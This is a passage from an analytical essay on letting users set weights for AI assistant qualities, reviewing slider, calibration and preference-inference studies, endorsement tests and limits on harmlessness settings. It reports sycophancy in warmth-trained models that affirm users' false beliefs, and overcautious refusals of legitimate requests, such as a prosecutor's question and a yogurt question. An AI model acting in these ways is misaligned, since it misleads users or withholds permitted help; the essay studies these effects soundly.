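Bo and colleagues did the opposite and used stated preferences as the standard. Before trying any chatbot, their 14 participants rated their own preferences from 1 to 10, for example between budget and luxury. They then used four chatbots for one task each, covering gifts, holidays, restaurants and recipes. One chatbot had the slider, and another had the calibration exercise, in which people chose between pairs of answers written at different steering strengths. The self-adjusting chatbot changed the strength in response to messages, so "too expensive" moved it towards budget. The fourth relied on prompting alone.

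Bo and colleagues scored the answers by comparing them with Yelp reviews. A gift suggestion counted as luxurious if its text was more similar to reviews of expensive businesses than to reviews of cheap ones. The table shows how closely that score followed people's self-ratings and the steering strength.

| Control | Correlation with self-rated preference | Correlation with steering strength |
|---|---|---|
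| Slider | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Calibration by comparisons | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Learning from messages | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Prompting alone | 0.11 | – |

When Bo and colleagues compared steering strengths with people's self-ratings, the slider came closest, followed by calibration and then learning from messages. The chatbot's answers matched the self-ratings best under calibration, but much of that match could have come from people correcting the chatbot in conversation, because the strengths calibration inferred had almost no relationship with the answers. One participant's calibration ended at −75, strongly towards budget, and they had to keep asking for options such as designer brands.

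The calibration was crude. Suppose it starts by comparing answers at strengths of −50 and 50, and the person slightly prefers the one at 50. The lower strength then moves halfway towards 50, to 0. If the person next slightly prefers the answer at 0, the upper strength moves to 25, and the system uses the average, 12.5. One careless choice can shift the result a lot, and the procedure had only two or three rounds to correct it.

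With 14 people, the difference between 0.46 and 0.59 is far too small to rank the slider and the calibration. The reported p-values, both below 0.001, overstate the evidence. A correlation of 0.46 among 14 independent observations would have a p-value of about 0.10, so the test must have treated several answers from the same conversation as independent. The prompting baseline was also weak, since people got no help describing what they wanted and the model had only 9 billion parameters.

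This study's benchmark is itself a stated preference, which gave the slider an advantage. Rating yourself 8 out of 10 for luxury is nearly the same act as moving a slider towards luxury, so the slider's correlation mainly shows that people gave similar answers twice and that the steering worked. Satisfaction is a more neutral measure, but neither it nor people's sense of control differed significantly between the four chatbots.

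### When people choose between the two models

A fairer test is to build both kinds of model for the same person, show them how the models differ, and let them choose. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues did this in *WeBuildAI* (2019) with people involved in 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that sends surplus food to shelters, food pantries and similar groups. The non-profit wanted an algorithm to recommend where each donation should go. The participants included its staff, volunteers, food donors and people who worked for the recipient groups.

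Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed in factors such as travel time, neighbourhood poverty, number of clients and time since the last donation. From these answers, the researchers inferred a weight for each factor, using a model similar to Bradley–Terry but with normally distributed noise in each choice. In a second session, participants wrote their own rules by assigning points to the factors. They tried the rules on a few pairs of recipients and could adjust them. Thirteen participants then judged another 50 to 100 pairs so that the researchers could retrain the models inferred from their choices.

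In the third session, participants saw graphs of both models without being told which was which. They also reviewed every case where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant's own answers to 50 new comparisons. Of the 15 people who completed this session, 10 chose the inferred model and 5 chose their own rules.

That result slightly favours inference. If people had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 30% of the time. Many had also built the inferred model last, so it reflected their most recent thinking. Others thought it weighed the factors with more nuance than their own rules, which often awarded points in steps.

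The inferred models also predicted the new comparisons better, averaging 83% accuracy compared with 78% for the rules. They were more accurate for 10 of the 14 people with full data, tied for one and less accurate for three. As in PRISM, this test suits the inferred models because they were trained to predict choices.

Four of the five people who preferred their own rules did so because the rules handled the factors better. The inferred models had learned patterns these people disagreed with, such as consistently favouring larger organisations. The fifth, who ran a shelter and food pantry, kept his rules even though they matched only 76% of his answers and the inferred model matched 90%. He trusted the rules because he had thought them through, but he didn't trust his answers to individual cases.

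A member of the organisation's staff chose the inferred model instead. Her stated rules favoured poor neighbourhoods, while her choices gave more weight to travel time and the date of the last donation. She liked the rules as a way of pushing herself beyond day-to-day concerns, but she considered those two factors the most important in practice. Both methods captured something she cared about, and only she could decide which should guide the algorithm.

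The two methods also influenced each other. One volunteer had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones. While writing her rules, she decided that size shouldn't matter, and she tried to apply this in the next set of comparisons. Her final inferred model therefore learned from choices that writing the rules had changed. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues intended the methods to work together, so the 10–5 split doesn't show what people would choose if a system had learned only from their behaviour.

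Sharing out food also differs from choosing how an assistant should write. The participants were making policy for other people and spent several hours on it, longer than most users will spend on a settings page.

### Learning weights from fewer answers

Fifty comparisons are too many for most users, but well-chosen questions can reduce the number. Suppose a system can write pairs of answers whose weighted totals tie at any given weight on accuracy, and the person always picks the answer with the higher total under their own weights. The first pair ties at 0.5. If the person picks the more accurate answer, their weight on accuracy is above 0.5, and the next pair ties at 0.75. Five such choices narrow the weight to a range of about 0.03. Real people are less consistent, so a system needs extra questions to catch mistakes, and still more for each added attribute.

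It also helps if people fall into recognisable groups. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) modelled each reader's judgements separately and recorded how much each feature of a text contributed. The readers formed two clusters. Most general readers were in one, while readers from a dataset that included literature students were split between both. The models had no information about the readers' backgrounds, so these differences came from the judgements alone.

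If everyone's weight on accuracy were either 0.6 or 0.8, about 13 choices between answers A and B would typically identify a person's group with 95% confidence, assuming the same consistency as before. But someone who fits neither group would get the wrong weights with just as much confidence.

Another way to learn more from each question is to let people say that they can't decide. Someone who finds A and B equally good probably has a weight close to 0.71, which is more informative than a forced choice between them. In simulations for *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) found that allowing this answer could considerably reduce the number of questions needed. When undecided simulated people had to choose and did so arbitrarily or by a rule of thumb, the system learned their preferences less accurately, though the size of the loss depended on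 the measure.

Flanigan and Si also raise a problem that more comparisons can't solve. Some preferences concern a whole pattern of decisions, so no single comparison can express them. Suppose someone wants their news summaries to draw equally on left-wing and right-wing outlets over a month. When choosing between a left-wing and a right-wing summary, they might pick each half of the time. A system that infers weights from these choices would give the source no weight, even though the person cares a great deal about the balance. Flanigan and Si prove that the strongest preferences of this kind can't be detected from separate comparisons. A slider with one weight per attribute couldn't express this preference either, although asking people directly is the obvious remedy.

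The food study suggests a partial solution. Its comparisons included how many donations each recipient had received in the past three months, so people could favour those who had received fewer. An assistant could likewise treat the sources of its last ten summaries as a feature of the next one. This works only if the developer anticipates which patterns people care about.

### Inferring first and letting the user edit

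A system can also infer the weights, show them to the user and accept corrections. Two of Bo and colleagues' participants wanted something like this. One wanted to adjust the strength the chatbot had learned, and the other to edit the information it had about them. A third felt judged when the chatbot attributed a preference to them that they hadn't intended.

*Textual User Taste* reports the most consistent gains from combining its written taste profile with the usual numerical summary of behaviour, which remained better for compact prediction. Users could steer the profile by asking for more of something, but requests for less were harder to handle, as were conflicts between what users said and what they did. The paper concludes that developers need explicit policies for these cases and a record of where each piece of information came from.

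The simplest policy is to average the two sources, giving more weight to the more certain one:

combined weight = (stated weight / s² + inferred weight / e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

Here s is the standard error of the stated weight and e is that of the inferred weight. Suppose a person sets accuracy to 0.8, the system assigns that setting a standard error of 0.15, and the weight inferred from the person's choices is 0.6. After six choices, the combined weight is 0.68. After 50, it is 0.62, and the person's setting has almost no effect.

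That is sensible if the person simply misjudged the slider. If they moved it to break a habit of picking short answers, the system will gradually restore the habit. The formula can't distinguish the two cases because its inputs are the same in both. A safer design would keep the setting at 0.8 until the user changes it, and use their choices only to suggest a change. It could show them A and B, explain that their recent choices fit B better while their setting selects A, and ask which they want from now on.

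## Whether people endorse the weights they set

A person *endorses* a setting if they still approve of it after seeing what it does and thinking it over. For example, someone endorses their accuracy setting of 0.8 if they compare answers A and B, think about the difference, and keep the setting.

Most studies of sliders measure satisfaction, a feeling of control, or predictive accuracy, which are easier to measure than whether people endorse the weights they set. People who are satisfied with the answers they got might have liked the answers from another setting just as much. People can also feel in control because they wrongly believe the slider works. Predictive accuracy is how well the weights match a person's choices, but people sometimes endorse weights that match badly. In the food donation study by Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, for example, one man kept his own rules even though the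 inferred model predicted his answers better.

Four tests come closer to endorsement, though a person can pass any of them for the wrong reason.

| Test | What the person does | Misleading reason for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping | Leaves the setting alone after seeing its answers | They never went back to the settings page |
| Choosing again | Sets the weights afresh some weeks later | They remember the old number |
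| Blind preference | Prefers the setting's answers to the default's without knowing which is which | The default is bad for everybody |
| Defence | Stands by the setting after seeing what it costs them | They want to look consistent |

The keeping test is the easiest to run because a company already has the logs. Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues let users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, choose which algorithm picked their films. A quarter of users tried switching, and most of those switched only a few times before settling on one algorithm. The logs would look the same whether these users had found the algorithm they wanted or lost interest in the feature.

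The food donation study came closest to the defence test, because participants reviewed the cases where their two models disagreed before choosing one. But both models came from the same person, so the study did not compare a person's model with a default. Nobody appears to have blindly compared an assistant's default answers with the answers a person's own attribute weights select, or to have run all four tests on the same people.

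### Comparing a tuned setting with the default

Harper and colleagues (2015) did compare people's own settings with a default, also on MovieLens. Users adjusted how popular or obscure their recommended films were, then judged the new list against the original. According to the GroupLens research group's own summary, *putting users in control of their recommendations*, users said the adjusted list was more helpful for finding films to watch, fitted their preferences better and had a more appropriate level of popularity.

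This is good evidence that people approve of a setting just after choosing it. It's weaker evidence that they endorse it, because people who have just tuned a list can probably recognise it and may favour it because they made it.

The default may also have been poor. Most users wanted more popular films than the site was recommending, while a minority wanted more obscure ones. Suppose the default popularity is 50 out of 100, seven of ten users choose 70 and three choose 30, and all ten prefer their own list to the original. Moving the default to 70 would have given the seven the same list without a slider, though the other three would still need some kind of control. A fair test of the slider would therefore compare each person's list with the best single default as well as with the existing one.

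### Whether people know what they want before they see it

The argument that people will endorse the weights they set assumes that they know what they value, that the available sliders cover those values, that the system follows the slider settings, and that their values stay the same from one situation to the next. Studies of people using sliders give some evidence on each assumption.

People often recognise what they want only once they see it. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) describes a writing tool that makes new sliders for every prompt. It has a language model write 30 drafts, finds the directions in the model's activations along which the drafts differ most, and uses a second model to name those directions. The user gets up to three sliders, with labels such as "formality" or "urgency", and each one sets how strongly the model is steered along its direction.

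Before seeing the sliders, the 16 participants said what they wanted to change about a draft. Afterwards, all 16 agreed that the sliders offered things they wanted to adjust, and 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. One participant wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable and found a slider called "dissonance". They said, "I couldn't think of how to describe it, but I like that slider."

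It's hard to tell whether a user who sets a slider already had that preference or formed it while using the slider. Mallavarapu and Gu cite Slovic's argument that people often form their preferences on the spot, from the options in front of them. If so, different sliders would have led to different preferences, and users might have endorsed those too.

*Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a developer who chooses which options to suggest has a large influence on what people end up approving. The paper studied software that builds a custom interface for a person's task and asks questions about how the interface should look. When the 12 participants expressed a preference in response to a question, they picked an option the system had suggested 79% of the time.

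An earlier part of the study shows why keeping a setting can be weak evidence of endorsement. Kim and colleagues showed ten people finished interfaces, asked what they would change, and got 332 requests. Yet participants often said they wouldn't have thought of changing anything because the interfaces looked complete. One said plain boxes would have made it obvious that he could still change things. A well-written answer may have the same effect, leading someone to keep a setting only because nothing about the result suggests an alternative.

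### How people find a setting

People also need to learn how the numbers affect the output. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns phrases in a prompt into controls, such as a slider for "funny" and a counter for "3 paragraphs". The study's 12 participants made 86% of their adjustments with sliders. Some said they had to get used to a slider's scale, particularly when its extremes were hard to imagine. For attributes such as "professional", one participant had to "test the maximum first to find where the boundary is" before they could interpret the values in between.

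The first number a person picks is partly a guess about the scale. Someone who sets the accuracy weight to 0.6 before trying 0 and 1, and to 0.8 afterwards, has probably learned what the slider does and needn't have changed their mind about accuracy. A test of whether people endorse their weights should start only after they have learned how the slider works. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing sample answers at both ends of a slider, which would help people learn this sooner.

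Words were sometimes harder to calibrate than sliders. One participant using ordinary prompts wanted a text cut to 50% of its length, got one cut to 20%, and could try to correct this only by adding more adverbs to the prompt. In tasks where the researchers specified four qualities for the text, raters who didn't know which method had produced each text judged that people met an average of 3.61 of them with the controls and 3.31 with prompting alone. Because the researchers chose the targets, this shows that the controls helped people reach a goal, but not that people would have endorsed a goal they set themselves.

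People can also value a slider without being attached to any one setting. Of the 16 people who tried the five-level complexity slider in the study by Panigrahi and August, 13 appreciated the flexibility. Seven typed the complexity they wanted when using an ordinary chatbot, including four who had not yet seen the slider. The researchers suggest that the best level may vary because even a professor may sometimes want a simple definition of a term from their own field. For someone like that, moving the slider often is a sign that it works, and a test that required them to keep one setting would give the wrong result.

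*DimSteer* shows most clearly that ease and approval can differ. Each participant revised five drafts with prompts and five with sliders. The first four rows in the table are median ratings out of 7, and the last three are the number of participants, out of 16, who chose each method.

| Measure | Prompting | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 2 |
| Effort | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration | 5 | 2 |
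| Success | 6 | 6 |
| Preferred overall | 5 | 11 |
| Felt more in control | 7 | 9 |
| Would use for own writing | 8 | 8 |

The sliders took much less effort and cut the average time per draft from 5.7 minutes to 3.2. But participants felt no more successful with them, and only half would choose them for their own writing. With 16 people, even the 11–5 split in overall preference could easily be chance. The sliders might be more useful in practice than in the study, where participants had to rely on them and couldn't freely switch to prompts. Several asked for both. The results support offering sliders as a quick way to make changes, but a company that measured only effort would greatly overestimate how much people wanted them.

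### When the sliders leave something out

People can only set weights on the attributes a developer has listed. In an earlier test of the method behind *DimSteer*, eight people wrote 245 requests for style changes across 20 prompts. The top two automatically discovered attributes covered, on average, 44% of those requests. In the later study, five of the 16 participants added their own slider. Five of Zhang and colleagues' 12 participants edited the prompt directly when no control did what they wanted.

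People who can't add an attribute may use another one in its place, so whether they endorse a set of weights depends on which attributes were available. Suppose someone wants answers that cite good sources, and the only related slider is accuracy. They set it to 0.9, get somewhat better sources and keep the setting for months. If the developer then adds a slider for sources, they might lower accuracy to 0.6. They had approved of 0.9 because it was the best available way to get good sources, not because they valued accuracy that highly.

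### Sliders that do nothing

The third premise is that the sliders do what their labels describe. Sliders often have side effects, and *DimSteer*'s users noticed them. When asked whether the sliders changed only what their labels described, users gave a median rating of 4.5 out of 7, close to neutral. Thirteen of the 16 users used a view that highlighted the changes between drafts.

People may approve of a slider that has no real effect. *The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) reports that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. A fake slider raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a seven-point scale.

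The effect was much smaller in a later experiment. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), 762 US adults browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had a slider that showed posts at a chosen level of popularity. Others had an identical-looking slider that showed a random set of posts, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no control. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was equivalent to about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. An analysis of 123 people browsing their own Twitter feeds also found little difference.

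Hsu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the gap. The feed in the 2018 study showed ten posts at a time, so moving even a fake slider gave people something new to read. In the later study, users could get more posts by scrolling. Part of the original "placebo" effect may therefore have been a real benefit.

The average is also small partly because only about 30% of people who had a slider used it. Using the fake slider raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and people who felt more in control tended to be more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues think this is because users expected the slider to improve the feed. However, people chose whether to use it, so those who did may have differed from the rest in ways the analysis didn't capture.

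Broader research on choice also suggests that the illusion of control is weaker than psychologists once thought. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. Having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they wanted unless it actually improved their chances.

A useless slider probably won't make users much happier. More worryingly, people in the 2018 study often took responsibility when a feed did not match their expectations. Someone who sets accuracy to 0.8 and keeps getting errors might likewise blame how they asked the question, then keep the broken setting and even defend it. Researchers could test for this by telling participants that some controls may not work, then including a dummy slider. If people endorse the dummy's settings as often as the real ones, their endorsement is weak evidence about the weights.

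### Weights chosen with only a few cases in mind

Even experts with working controls make mistakes when they judge a setting by its first results. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth et al., 2023) studied how reinforcement learning experts choose the reward values from which a system learns. The experts tried some values, watched the system's behaviour and adjusted the values, but often ended up with faulty rewards. Values tuned for one learning algorithm could work badly with another. The experts also tended to judge each action by itself, while the algorithms maximise the total reward over time.

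Someone who adjusts a slider until three answers look right may end up with weights that suit only that model and those three questions. They would sincerely endorse the setting that day, but might reject it after seeing how it changed the next hundred answers.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a way to handle this in 2017, called *inverse reward design*. The system treats the weights a person has set as evidence about their true weights, but only in the situations they had in mind. It assumes that people tend to pick settings that gave good results in those situations:

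P(setting | true weights) = exp(β × V(setting)) / sum of exp(β × V) over all possible settings

V is the value, judged by the person's true weights, of the outputs a setting produces in the situations they considered, and β is how reliably they pick good settings. After the person chooses a setting, the probability of each set of true weights is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that someone with those weights would choose that setting.

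Suppose someone tries a slider that sets the weight on accuracy, using only the heat pump question with A and B as the candidate answers, and leaves it at 0.6. The slider moves in steps of 0.1. The eight settings from 0 to 0.7 select B, and the three from 0.8 to 1 select A. Let β be 10, and suppose that before the person touches the slider, their true weight on accuracy is equally likely to be 0.3, 0.6 or 0.8.

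| True weight on accuracy | Probability after the person chooses 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 35% |
| 0.8 | 24% |

The system rates a true weight of 0.3 as more likely than 0.6, the number the person chose, because it has learned only that they were happy with B. Someone who cares mostly about brevity is the most likely to be happy with that answer. If the person had also tried questions on which 0.3 and 0.6 select different answers, their choice would be better evidence for 0.6.

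Inverse reward design matters most for attributes that made no difference while the person was choosing weights. Say the assistant also has a slider for safety warnings, and the person sets it to zero while asking for recipes that need no warnings. Later they ask about combining two medicines. Taken literally, the setting means the assistant should give warnings no weight. Under inverse reward design, a person who cares a lot about warnings was as likely to choose zero as one who doesn't, because the recipes would have been the same. The system therefore can't infer from the setting how much this person values warnings.

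Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the system act cautiously in such cases. In their example, a robot's designer never thought about lava when setting its rewards. The designer's choices therefore contain no information about lava, so the robot avoids it. An assistant could similarly include the warning about medicines, or ask whether the person wants it.

An assistant that is cautious about applying a setting to new kinds of questions would annoy some users who mean exactly what they set, such as someone who has considered medical questions and still wants no warnings. To avoid this, the system would have to record which examples users saw when they chose the setting and let them confirm that it applies elsewhere.

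### Whether weights last

There is little direct evidence for the fourth premise, that people's values hold across situations. The weights that Chen and colleagues inferred from the PRISM ratings often changed from one conversation to the next, but that may be because people want different things on different topics. If so, they could still endorse a separate setting for each topic.

Kim and colleagues looked for stable preferences across three sessions with each of their 12 participants. When people faced a similar design decision twice, they were no more likely to make the same choice than in a shuffled comparison. But each task led to a different interface, so the study contained only six pairs of similar decisions and barely tested whether people would repeat their choices.

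People were more consistent about how they wanted the system to ask them questions. How receptive they were in the first two sessions predicted how receptive they were in the third, with a correlation of 0.69. Three participants then used the system for another six or seven sessions over three to four days. From the fourth session, it adapted to a profile based on each person's behaviour and survey responses.

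At the end, the researchers showed these three people their profiles as six sliders, for settings such as how often the system asked questions and how noticeable the questions were. All three broadly agreed with their profiles. They preferred adjusting the sliders to choosing question types from a checklist, and wanted a single profile that they could adapt to the task.

This result is small but encouraging for a design in which the system infers a setting and the user corrects it. It doesn't show that people endorse attribute weights, because the sliders controlled the system's questions, not the qualities of its answers. The three participants had also volunteered to return, so they may have liked the system more than most users would.

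The same study gives a reason to ask people what they endorse instead of inferring it from their behaviour. Participants rated the questions they ignored almost as welcome as those they acted on (3.97 and 3.98 out of 5). Some liked having the option, and others used it to confirm that they preferred the existing design. A company that removed every rarely used control could therefore remove some that people valued.

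Three or four days is also a short time for testing stability. *PRISM-X* (2026), by Kirk and colleagues, re-recruited 530 of the original 1,500 PRISM participants two years later.

Fine-tuning on individual data may have helped so little because people's preferences changed a lot over those two years, because most people wanted similar things, or because the original conversations contained too little information about each person. The result therefore can't show how stable preferences are. It also can't show whether someone who rated factuality at 90 two years ago would do so again, because it concerns models trained on people's preferences, not weights people set themselves.

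*PRISM-X* shows that long follow-ups are possible, though only about 35% of participants came back. People aged 18 to 24 fell from 20% of the first sample to 15% of the second, while those aged 55 to 64 rose from 13% to 18%. Some of that shift may be due to participants being two years older. But if younger people's preferences change faster, losing more of them would make weights look more stable than they are.

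### The missing experiment

Existing technology is enough to run a proper test of endorsement, in which people would set their weights, use them for a while, compare the results blind and then set the weights again.

Participants would first try both ends of each slider on their own questions to learn what the numbers did. The researchers would record their settings and have them use the assistant for several weeks. Each week it would apply their own weights, the best single default or another participant's weights, and nobody would know which. The study would include another participant's weights because people may like any change from the default. If they like a stranger's weights as much as their own, there is no benefit in letting them choose.

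Next, participants would compare pairs of answers to their own past questions without knowing which setting had produced each one. Many questions would be useless for this because both settings would select the same answer. Suppose the default weight on accuracy is 0.6 and the participant chose 0.8. The settings select different answers only if the two best candidates tie at a weight between 0.6 and 0.8. If the weights at which candidates tie are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that happens for one question in five, so ten useful comparisons would take about 50 questions.

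Ten comparisons are too few to tell whether one person prefers the answers from their own setting. If they prefer those answers 60% of the time, a standard test would need about 190 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Testing a group is practical. If 200 people make ten comparisons each, and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.1, a study could detect an average preference of 55%.

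Blinding would also be imperfect, because a person who asked for short answers can guess that the 200-word answer came from their setting and the 450-word one from the default. Comparing answers produced with their settings to answers produced with those of a stranger who chose similar brevity would partly solve this, because length would no longer reveal which settings were theirs.

Finally, participants would set the sliders again without seeing their old values. Each slider should start from a random position. If people who start at 0.2 end up lower than those who start at 0.9, the starting position is influencing their settings. The researchers should also compare the answers that the old and new settings select, since the size of a slider change may not show whether the selected answer changes.

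The blind comparisons and the second setting can disagree, and each combination has a different likely explanation.

| Prefers own setting's answers blind? | Chooses similar weights again? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The weights express something the person wants |
| Yes | No | Several settings suit them, or their needs have changed |
| No | Yes | They like the idea of the setting more than its results |
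| No | No | The first setting was largely a guess |

The defence test is most useful for the third group, who keep asking for accuracy but keep preferring the shorter, less careful answer. The researchers would show them the cases where they went against their own setting, along with any errors in the answers they preferred. Some would lower the weight on accuracy, while others would keep it and say that the slider is there to stop them from choosing the easier answer. The researchers should ask again a month later, since people can also regret a decision they made while someone was watching.

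## Which attributes users should be free to weight

Research systems often treat harmlessness as one more attribute to trade against helpfulness. In the example prompt from Lee and colleagues, the user requests 80% harmlessness and 20% helpfulness, then asks how to make a bomb. Their method would also let the user choose 0% harmlessness and 100% helpfulness.

Suppose a system scores three possible answers to that question and picks the one with the highest weighted total.

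| Answer | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Total at w = 0.2 | Total at w = 0.6 | Total at w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | **0.90** |
| General facts about explosives | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.50 | **0.70** | 0.85 |
| Working instructions | 0.0 | 1.0 | **0.80** | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Here w is the weight on harmlessness, and the response that gives the bomb instructions scores higher whenever w is below 0.4. The user may want this, but the people the bomb could harm have had no say in the weight.

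Attributes differ in who is harmed when a user lowers their weight, and in whether that person can tell. Length and tone are mostly matters of taste, and a user who sets brevity too high can see that the answer is too short and change the setting. A loss of accuracy or candour is harder to notice because people often ask questions whose answers they can't judge. Lowering the weight on safety may harm people who never see the setting. These categories can overlap, since shortening an answer can remove a warning about a medicine.

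### The case for wide control

The most direct argument for letting users set every weight is autonomy. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) lists control over a model's behaviour and a sense of ownership among the main benefits of personalised language models. But a setting adds little to users' autonomy if they don't know what they give up by using it.

People also differ in what they consider harmful. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary et al., 2024) gives the examples of game developers who need violent dialogue and a publisher in the Arab and Islamic regions that wants no alcohol in its stories. In one of the paper's tests, a standard Llama model refused to say why all the targets in a case might be male college students of colour, even though the prompt described a public prosecutor's office. Such cases show that one safety standard serves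 some people badly, but not that everyone should be able to turn safety off.

The last argument is that no compromise between attributes is right for everybody, so the developer's compromise has no special authority. Kirk and colleagues point out that companies typically tuned their models on the judgements of fewer than 100 crowdworkers. In one project, five contractors supplied half the data. Arbitrary defaults are a good reason to let users change them, but also a reason to set limits more openly, as Kirk and colleagues recommend. They propose three tiers: unchangeable restrictions set by national or supranational authorities, further restrictions or requirements chosen by the provider, and the user's own preferences within those bounds.

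### The case for limits

Harm to other people is the strongest reason for a limit, because the user can't consent for them. Providers are often too cautious about what counts as harm, which is the usual objection to such limits. A single harmlessness score makes the problem worse because it covers both slurs in a game script and instructions for a bomb. This overcaution is a reason to narrow the limits, but not to let users trade away other people's safety.

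Hidden trade-offs are a weaker reason, since people can sensibly accept less accuracy if they know they are doing so. ChatGPT already has a setting for how long the model thinks, which lets users give up some answer quality for speed. But it can be hard for users to know how much quality they are giving up at any given time. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company unintentionally lowered the "Extended" thinking level for one model in January 2026 and restored it on February 4. During those weeks, users who chose "Extended" got less thinking under the same label.

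Dependence is the hardest risk to judge. Kirk and colleagues count usefulness and empathy as benefits, but warn that a more useful model may lead to addiction and over-reliance, and that people may treat a more empathetic one as human. They also warn that models which reinforce each person's biases could polarise a society. However, people rely on anything that works well, so reliance alone can't justify limiting what users can set. A provider would need evidence that a setting leaves people worse off, for example by isolating them.

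### Warmth as the hard case

Training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate, even though warmth looks like a matter of taste. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their meaning or facts. They then trained GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, a Mistral model and a Qwen model on the rewritten replies.

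The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the test. The table shows how much warmth training raised them.

| Test | Questions | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 500 | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 500 | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 125 | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 500 | 4.9 |

After adjusting for differences between models and tests, Ibrahim and colleagues estimate an average rise of 7.4 points. The range of 10 to 30 points in their abstract presumably reflects particular models and kinds of message, since no test averaged a rise that large on plain questions.

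The gap in error rates between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness. When the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the gap was 11 points. Ibrahim and colleagues call this sycophancy, meaning that the model affirms the user's beliefs whether or not they are true. But the warm models made about 7 points more errors even when the user stated no belief, so only about 4 of the 11 points reflect extra agreement with the user.

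Several checks suggest that warmth itself caused the errors. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama on one test. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect to 7.0 points. The researchers also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The error rates of these versions ranged from 3 points above those of the originals to 13 points below. The warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate warmth.

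The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) tested cold training on only two models. The version published in *Nature* added GPT-4o, with similar results, which is a useful check, though the same team ran it. The title also changed to the more cautious claim that warmth training "can" reduce accuracy.

The study doesn't rule out a model that is both warm and accurate. Training rewarded the models for imitating warm replies, with no separate score for accuracy. In a weighted sum, this is like raising the weight on warmth and giving accuracy none. The researchers suggest rewarding both together, but say it is an open question whether that would work. If it did, the conflict would come from the training method rather than the attributes.

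### Why ChatGPT's warmth setting may behave differently

Ibrahim and colleagues changed the models' parameters, while someone who chooses "More" warmth in ChatGPT changes a setting on a finished product. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* says users keep the same capabilities and change only the "vibe", but it gives no accuracy figures.

OpenAI says that choosing less warmth should not change an answer's length or completeness, but it doesn't say this about choosing more. In its example of advice on preparing for a job interview, the cooler answer recommends researching the company and confirming the logistics, while the warmer one leaves out both and adds "You've got this". One example doesn't establish how the product usually behaves, but it shows how a friendlier answer can lose content without looking worse.

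The closest evidence comes from another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, who used hidden instructions to ask three unchanged models to be warm. Accuracy still tended to fall, but by less and not as consistently. The largest drops were 14 points for the Qwen model and 12 for the larger Llama, both when users stated false beliefs. ChatGPT's setting might work similarly, since OpenAI has used hidden instructions to change a model's default personality. But ChatGPT's models are newer, and OpenAI may have trained them to stay accurate when asked to be warm.

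Anyone with access could test this by asking the same 1,625 questions with the setting on More, Default and Less. If the normal error rate were 15%, that many questions would give about an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 3.5 percentage points. The test should include messages that express sadness or false beliefs, because the people who most want a warm assistant may be the ones who write them.

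### Three ways to limit a setting

A provider can require a minimum level of an attribute instead of relying on its weight alone. A minimum of 0.75 for harmlessness rules out the bomb instructions at every slider position. A user who sets the weight on harmlessness to 0.2 then gets the general facts, the most helpful answer left. The minimum has to apply to each answer rather than to an average, because an assistant could average 0.95 on harmlessness while giving working instructions 5% of the time.

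A provider can also restrict the slider's range. If w is the lowest weight on harmlessness that users can choose and both scores run from 0 to 1, the winning answer's harmlessness can be below that of the safest candidate by at most

(1 − w) / w

This follows because the winner can gain at most 1 in helpfulness, which has a weight of at most 1 − w. With a lowest weight of 0.8, the largest possible loss of harmlessness is 0.25. With 0.5, it is 1, which gives no protection. In the bomb example, a lowest weight of 0.8 guarantees the same harmlessness of 0.75 as the minimum level does, but the assistant then refuses outright at every setting above 0.8, even though it could have given the general facts.

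Both limits depend on accurate scores. If the reward model wrongly gives the instructions 0.5 for harmlessness, they win at a weight of 0.5, but the minimum of 0.75 still excludes them. If the reward model instead penalises harmless answers, like the one that favoured refusing questions about yogurt, a strict minimum would make those refusals compulsory.

A restricted range suits warmth better, because moderate warmth may reduce accuracy only slightly. The provider would measure accuracy at each position and end the slider where errors start to rise. The warmth study doesn't show where that point is, because it mainly compared each original model with a single version already close to its maximum warmth.

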